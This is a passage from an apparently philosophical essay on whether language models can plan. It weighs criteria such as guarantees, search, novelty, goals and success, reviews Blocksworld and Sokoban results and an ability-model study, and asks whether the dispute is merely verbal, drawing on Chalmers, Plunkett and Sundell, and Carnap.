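The guarantee criterion excludes people who make occasional mistakes, even in its most plausible form, which requires only soundness and lets people use paper. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner calls judging machines against an inflated picture of human ability *anthropofabulation*, and requiring a guarantee seems to be an example.

A guarantee isn't sufficient for planning either. Putting every block on the table and then rebuilding is guaranteed to work, but it requires no look-ahead. The criterion does well on the last two questions, because a proof lets us predict how a method will perform on problems nobody has tried. It does worse on the second question, because researchers valued guarantees long before language models existed but still counted STRIPS as a planner.

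### Search and habit

The search criterion excludes much of what people do well. A driver who takes the usual route home compares no alternatives, and neither does a chess master who sees the right move immediately. This exclusion seems right because it applies only to the occasion, and both can still plan at other times. The distinction also helps predict what happens if the road closes, because a driver can find a new route by considering where the other roads lead, but not by habit alone.

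Requiring a system to compare alternatives is harder to defend. Suppose Maya thinks of one order for her errands, follows it through in her head, sees that it gets her to the train on time, and sets off. She considered no alternative, but it would be odd to deny that she planned. If she had predicted that she would miss the train, she would have looked for another order, so her prediction affected her choice. Look-ahead that affects the choice therefore seems closer to what planning requires than a comparison of alternatives.

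Search seems sufficient for planning, even when it goes badly. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports cases in which Gemma-2-2B planned toward a wrong answer or chose the wrong one of several competing plans. We would say a person who did this was planning badly.

The main weakness of the search criterion is that it is hard to check, as the four "not known" entries in its column show.

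### How much novelty to require

People do worse on less familiar problems, as they did with the monsters and globes. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people playing a game for the first time used quick, shallow simulation. Most people will fail a test that requires expert planning under unfamiliar rules within a few minutes. Researchers should therefore give people the same test and decide in advance how much novelty to require, because no model can meet a requirement that rises each time a model passes.

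Even a moderate novelty requirement is wrong for planning on a particular occasion, because breadth-first search explores the same states whether it is solving a problem for the first time or the second. Novelty is more reasonable as a condition for having a general ability to plan. Millière and Rathkopf similarly connect competence with general and flexible methods, and deny that a table of memorized sums can add.

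Solving new problems isn't enough to count as planning, since the Blocksworld policy handles any number of new arrangements without looking ahead. Success under new rules is better evidence, because a method made for one domain usually won't work in another.

### Thermostats and other goals

A thermostat has a target temperature that causes it to turn on the heating, but it doesn't meet the goal criterion because the target doesn't put any steps in order. A washing machine carries out steps in order, but it doesn't meet the criterion either, because no representation of clean clothes determines the order.

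The Blocksworld policy is a more serious problem for the goal criterion. The goal arrangement determines which block it moves next, so it meets the criterion without predicting where a move leads. *Axes of planning in LLMs partial lit review*, a forum post, gives a similar example. One robot travels a mile north each day because its goal is to reach the North Pole, while another just travels a mile north each day. The criterion captures a real difference between them, since changing the destination would redirect only the first. But the first robot might just check its compass every morning, without predicting anything about the journey.

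A represented goal therefore makes behaviour goal-directed but isn't enough for planning, though it may be necessary if any preference between outcomes counts as a goal. As the two robots show, the criterion is also useful for predicting what would happen if the goal changed. Researchers can test such predictions, as they did by replacing "rabbit" with "green".

### Success and the lookup table

The success criterion is the easiest to check, and it is easy to apply equally to people and machines. Planning competitions used coverage long before language models could score well on it. But the criterion would count Block's lookup machine, or a similar machine that stores plans, as planning.

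Chapman's small circuit used no table of plans and still did not look ahead. So a supporter could argue that no such table could hold plans for all the problems Gemini might face, but this would not show that Gemini looks ahead.

Planning doesn't require success either. A family who carefully plan a picnic using last year's train timetable have still planned it, even if their train no longer runs. High coverage, meaning that a system solves a large share of the test problems, is therefore only evidence of planning. That evidence is stronger when the problems are harder to solve by other means.

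### A cluster of features

Perhaps planning is a cluster concept, like "game", with no single required feature. Some games have no winner and others need no skill, but anything with enough of the usual features is a game. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues similarly treat planning as a set of properties of behaviour and measure each separately. These properties include reaching the goal, avoiding impossible actions, checking the current state before acting and recognizing when no plan exists.

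Judging planning by several features avoids excluding people for a single weakness, and reporting each result separately is more informative than giving one score. But someone still has to decide how many features are enough and how much each one counts. Sceptics and enthusiasts could each choose weights that give the verdict they prefer on whether Gemini plans.

A cluster concept is most useful when its features usually occur together. If a person can write a good plan for an afternoon of errands, we expect them to notice when the errands won't fit. The systems that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested wrote many valid plans but rarely noticed that a task was impossible. We can therefore infer less from calling such a system a planner than from calling a person one.

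### Degrees of planning

Another proposal is that planning comes in degrees. The forum post on axes of planning lists several ways in which a system can plan more or less:

- how far ahead it looks
- how specific its expectations are
- how many options it considers
- how many steps depend on earlier ones
- whether it keeps to a plan or decides again at every step

Haiku prepares one specific word about a line ahead, while the models playing four-in-a-row consider several moves but mostly evaluate the position immediately after each. Neither clearly plans more than the other, because Haiku looks further ahead and the four-in-a-row models consider more options. Someone who thinks planning comes in degrees can accept this, just as we accept that one person can be taller and another heavier without either being clearly bigger.

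If we measure planning on a scale, we still have to say what a system must do to be on it at all. A thermostat, which has one option and no look-ahead, doesn't plan even a little.

### A minimal condition

Researchers in reinforcement learning have usually required a planner to have an explicit world model, a separate component that predicts what actions will do, but Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict the consequences of its actions somehow. If we also drop the requirement to compare several plans, the minimum for planning might be that the predicted consequences of possible actions affect the system's choice.

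This includes Maya with her single order of errands, and Leela's network when it follows a single line of play. It excludes the thermostat, the Blocksworld policy and habit. It also excludes a network that writes out the search of an unrelated maze, at least with respect to the written search.

The chess network trained on Stockfish's values is harder to classify. If its predicted chance of winning for each move counts as a predicted consequence, the network plans. But then so do Lind's simulated ravens, because the learned value of the stone is in effect a prediction of food. To exclude the ravens, the condition has to require predictions of later states, not just a score for each action. It is unknown whether the chess network makes such predictions internally.

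The version of that network that generates the position after each legal move does meet the condition, although it plays about as well as the other version. This is awkward, but the two versions differ in what they can adapt to. If a rule change altered where a piece ends up, a programmer could update the part that generates positions.

A person who uses a successor representation also meets the condition, because stored predictions of later situations affect their choice. But if a route closes, those predictions become out of date, so it seems reasonable to call this a limited form of planning.

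To write a long Sokoban plan in advance, Gemini probably has to keep track of where the boxes will be after each step, so the predicted results of the first forty moves affect the forty-first. But it might choose every move by a fixed rule, using the predictions only to know which situation the rule applies to. The Blocksworld policy would do the same if someone wrote out its moves in advance. So the condition should be more precise. A system is planning if its predictions of what an action would lead to affect whether it chooses *that* action.

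We don't know whether Gemini or Haiku meets this version of the criterion. In Haiku's case, "rabbit" might lead to "like" through a learned association, without any prediction of how the line would continue. The Sokoban agent is the clearest case among the networks. Bush and colleagues give examples in which it seems to plan when walls appear or disappear during a level.

Under this condition, a chess program that looks one move ahead would be planning. That may make the condition seem too easy to meet, but the program plans very little, and we can use the axes above to describe how little.

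Researchers could test whether Gemini plans without access to its activations. For example, they could add a rule to Blocksworld that a block can never leave the table once placed there. The method of first putting every block on the table would then make most towers impossible to build. If a model judges actions by where they lead, it should stop using that method when it reads the new rule. A model might also stop because it has learned a separate method for such cases, so the test would be more convincing with several unfamiliar rules, each of which makes a different habitual method fail.

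## Whether the dispute is only about a word

Someone who says language models can't plan and someone who says the newest ones can may just mean different things by "plan". If so, it seems they should declare the argument over. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, describes this as the apparent consequence of calling a dispute merely verbal.

The best-known example of a dispute about a word comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree with a squirrel on its trunk, and the squirrel moves too, so that the trunk always stays between them. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, but they disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left.

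In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means, and partly verbal if this is only part of the reason. Agreement can also be verbal, when people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. The researchers who studied Claude's rhymes and those who counted solved competition problems all say that language models plan, but neither result would give the other much support.

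### Banning the word

Chalmers proposes testing whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and looking for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about. That sentence has to be part of the original dispute, so that settling it either way should also settle the original question, at least if the parties are reasonable. For example, two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer may also disagree about whether he used the knife, in which case their dispute isn't just verbal. The dispute over whether Pluto is a planet seems more verbal, because the parties usually agree about its size and orbit.

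The ban must also cover close synonyms, which here means "reasoning", because both sides use it to explain what they mean by planning. The table also uses "solution" instead of "plan" for a valid sequence of actions. Kambhampati and colleagues claimed in 2024 that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification", so their claim covers checking solutions as well as finding them.

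| Original statement | Without the word | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Language models cannot plan | Their method doesn't guarantee a valid solution, or any solution | Both sides accept it |
| | GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 solved almost no problems with random names | Both sides can accept it |
| | Their correct solutions mostly come from similar ones in the training text | Fact, disputed for the newest models |
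| | They can't reliably find their own mistakes | Fact, may have changed since GPT-4 |
| | Nobody should act on their solutions without a verifier | Value |
| Frontier models can plan | Gemini 3.1 Pro solves about as many competition problems as Scorpion Maidu | Both sides can accept it |
| | It would do about as well on much longer problems or under unpublished rules | Fact, open |
| | It chooses actions because of where it predicts they will lead | Fact, open |
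| | The share of problems solved is what should count | Value |

The factual claims, such as those about the effect of random names, would be worth investigating even if the word "planning" had never existed. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning traces when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. A higher limit should let it solve any problems it failed only because it ran out of tokens, but should help less with those it failed because the random names removed familiar cues.

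The two sides should also expect different errors. A system that works from the stated rules should mostly go wrong by losing track of a block, while one that relies on resemblance should sometimes follow an old rule after someone has changed it.

### What both sides can accept

For disputes about what something is, Chalmers has a variant of the test that replaces the disputed word with two new ones, one for each side's definition. Let *planning₁* mean reliably returning valid solutions, and *planning₂* mean using a method that is sound and complete. Gemini plans₁ if solving two-thirds of the problems is reliable enough, but it doesn't plan₂. Both sides could accept this, since neither disputes Gemini's scores or its lack of a guarantee.

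One of the parties might still ask which of the two systems is really planning. Chalmers doubts that the question matters once they agree about each system's properties, unless they are interested in language itself.

The dispute is partly substantive, because evidence about retrieval could weaken either side's case. If researchers showed that all of Gemini's successes depended on its having seen similar problems, Corrêa and colleagues would have a reason to withdraw their conclusion, since they treat the scores as a sign of more than memorization. If researchers ruled this out, Kambhampati would have to give up the retrieval argument, though he could still decline to call what Gemini does planning because there is no guarantee. The disagreement about guarantees is partly about the word and partly about how much risk to accept.

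### Predictions that can fail

People also use the word to predict what a system will do next. If a delivery company tests a system on routes with twenty parcels and an engineer reports that it can plan, the manager will expect it to handle forty parcels, find another way when a bridge closes, and flag when no route meets the deadline. Two engineers could accept every published table and still disagree about what the system will do when the bridge closes. One of them will turn out to be wrong, which can't happen in the squirrel case.

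Both slogans have led to bad predictions. Anyone who concluded from o1-preview's near-perfect scores on ordinary Blocksworld that it could plan would have expected similar scores with new names, but they fell by almost half or more. Gemini solved 231 of the renamed problems, which would have surprised anyone who concluded from GPT-4's near-zero scores on them that language models can't plan.

Chalmers could reply that we can make all of these predictions without the word "plan", and that's true of each one separately. But the manager went from one success to several other expectations because the word suggests that these things go together, and whether they do is a question of fact.

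### Is planning one thing?

People argued about whether a yellow lump was really gold long before anyone knew about atoms. Their dispute was about more than the word "gold", because a single hidden property explained gold's colour, weight and resistance to acid. Whether a system really plans would also be more than a question about a word if a single hidden ability explained why it solves problems, handles new names and identifies impossible tasks.

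The 1,040-question study by Huang and colleagues, described at the start, is relevant here. It used 130 questions of each of eight kinds. Some concern only the present state or the next one, such as listing every action that is possible now. Others depend on everything that could happen later, such as naming an action that can never become possible. If all the answers relied on one ability, a model that is good at one kind of question should be good at the others, after allowing for their difficulty.

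Their preferred formula, p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), multiplies two chances, each of which depends on how far an ability θ exceeds the question's difficulty b. Suppose a model's first ability exceeds the difficulty by 4 and its second falls short by 2. The two chances are 98% and 12%, so the model has about a 12% chance of answering correctly. Improving the first ability further can't raise that above 12%, which makes the formula *non-compensatory*. A compensatory formula would subtract the shortfall from the surplus, leaving 2, and the chance would be 88%.

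Huang and colleagues compared several formulas by their error in predicting answers not used in the fitting, and by AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalize a formula for each extra parameter. Lower is better in every column.

| Formula | Error on held-out answers | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.357 | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| Two, compensatory | 0.353 | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| Two, non-compensatory | 0.325 | 20,978 | 21,408 |
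| Three, non-compensatory | 0.321 | 22,824 | 23,468 |
| Four, non-compensatory | 0.319 | 24,773 | 25,632 |

Requiring both abilities clearly improves the predictions, whereas letting one compensate for the other hardly improves them. The evidence for exactly two abilities is weaker, partly because four predict the held-out answers slightly better. BIC also penalises extra abilities more heavily as the number of observations grows. The published values imply that this number was taken to be nine, apparently the number of models, but the comparison had 27 test-takers because each model answered under three conditions. With ten or more observations, BIC would favour a single ability.

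Scale and written reasoning mainly improved the first ability. In a regression on the estimated abilities, the coefficient for model size was 4.34 for the first and 0.07 for the second. Written reasoning was associated with a gain of 1.81 in the first, enough to raise a 50% chance of success to 86%, and a small loss of 0.39 in the second.

Huang and colleagues call the second ability *structural enumeration*, which roughly means working out what can and can't happen across all the states. They tested this by giving a 27-billion-parameter model a correct list of everything that could become true. Its score on questions about which facts are reachable rose from 55% to 70%. A partial list lowered the score to 37%, and irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. Although the model could use a correct list, it usually couldn't produce one. When it had to write a program to generate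 the list, it scored only 35%, mostly because its programs described the problem incorrectly.

The other two kinds of question that mainly depend on the second ability fit this explanation less well. The correct information raised the score on questions about actions that can never become possible from only 7% to 10%. It didn't help with questions about facts that must hold at some point in every solution, but having the model analyse its failures and try again raised that score from 54% to 65%. The second ability may therefore be several abilities, and it isn't completely fixed.

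The study uses small, open models and relies on one benchmark, whose division into eight kinds of question may have shaped the result. Gemini's solutions in Sokoban, which is full of dead ends, suggest that a frontier model has some ability to answer the second kind of question.

Even if planning were firmly shown to involve two abilities, it could still be one activity, as running is although it takes both legs and lungs. Classical planners check single actions and explore the space of states within one search procedure. The finding would matter more for the manager's predictions. When the models in the study wrote out their reasoning, they correctly answered 63% of yes-or-no questions about whether an action could ever become possible, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right only 3% of the time when they had to name an impossible action themselves. Someone who had seen only the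 yes-or-no scores would badly overestimate how well the same models could find the dead ends in a new problem.

### Negotiating what the word should mean

People sometimes argue about a word because a practical decision depends on how it is used. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) imagine two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who have tasted the same chili. Oscar says it's spicy and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and each may be saying something true by their own standard. But if Oscar wins the argument, Callie will probably have to stop adding spice.

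Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*. The speakers use a word in different ways, and each recommends their own way by using it. Another of their examples is a debate on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. The callers disagreed about whether "athlete", and the honour that goes with it, should extend to a horse, though nobody disputed how fast he ran. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Sundell and Plunkett apply the same analysis to debates within philosophy.

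Saying that a system can plan also suggests that it is ready for a job like running a warehouse, and denying it suggests that the system needs supervision. On this reading, a paper with "LLMs can't plan" in its title is partly advice to engineers to attach a verifier. Corrêa and colleagues end their paper by asking what people should build with "planning-capable LLMs", which encourages readers to treat the matter as settled and start building. Neither paper presents itself as negotiating over a word, but on Plunkett and Sundell's account speakers can do this without noticing.

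This is compatible with most of what Chalmers says, because he accepts that words matter when they carry consequences. His example is "torture", a label that can change how people judge an act even after they agree on what happened. Marques is more sceptical. In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, she argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. For example, two engineers can disagree about whether Gemini needs a verifier even if both say that it plans, and they can argue about the word "plan" after agreeing that it needs one.

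### Exact replacements for stated purposes

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap would have replaced the ordinary concept of planning with a more exact one instead of asking what "planning" really means. In 1950 he described this task, which he called *explication*, as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful, and as simple as those three requirements allow.

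Similarities between things leave us some freedom in how to classify them. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that a whale is a fish, although he knows that it has lungs and warm blood. Zoologists adopted a concept of fish that excludes whales because it let them say more that was true of all fish.

For "it plans", the best replacement depends on what someone wants to know.

| Purpose | Replacement |
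|---|---|
| Acting on solutions that nobody will check | Every solution it returns is valid under a stated description of the problem |
| Choosing a system for routine work | It solves a stated share of problems of a stated kind and size, at a stated cost |
| Predicting how it will do on unfamiliar work | Its success rate falls by a stated amount when the rules are new |
| Explaining how it chooses | Changing its prediction of where an action leads can change whether it takes that action |

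The replacement in each row is more exact than the everyday word and less similar to it. No person satisfies the first, and a lookup table could satisfy the second. Such mismatches would be a serious fault in a definition of planning, but each replacement only has to serve its own purpose. Chalmers recommends much the same approach to words like "belief" and "meaning". He would ask what roles we want the thing to play and then see what can play each one, without expecting the same answer for every role.

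If researchers dropped the word, a title from 2024 and a conclusion from 2026 would no longer seem to contradict each other. It would also be easier to see which experiment would change whose mind. A manager who read that a system solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners would be less likely to assume that it could reroute trucks.

Some of the confusion would come back with other words, though. People could have the same argument about "prediction" in the last row of the table, and would then have to replace it with a description of which activations to change and what should happen to the output. Chalmers expects this and suggests repeating the test until the parties reach words they use in the same way.

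Dropping the word "planning" would also weaken the connection between research on language models and decades of work on classical planners and people. Without the word, fewer people might think of comparing Mystery Blocksworld with a puzzle about monsters and globes. The word also stands for expectations that nobody has written down yet, while a list of exact replacements covers only the situations its writers thought of. Outside research, people use the word to decide how much to blame someone, since it matters whether a harmful act was planned or impulsive, and a coverage score wouldn't help with that.

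Researchers can avoid most of these losses by using "planning" to name the subject but not to state their results. Biologists treat "life" this way, studying it without agreeing on whether viruses are alive.
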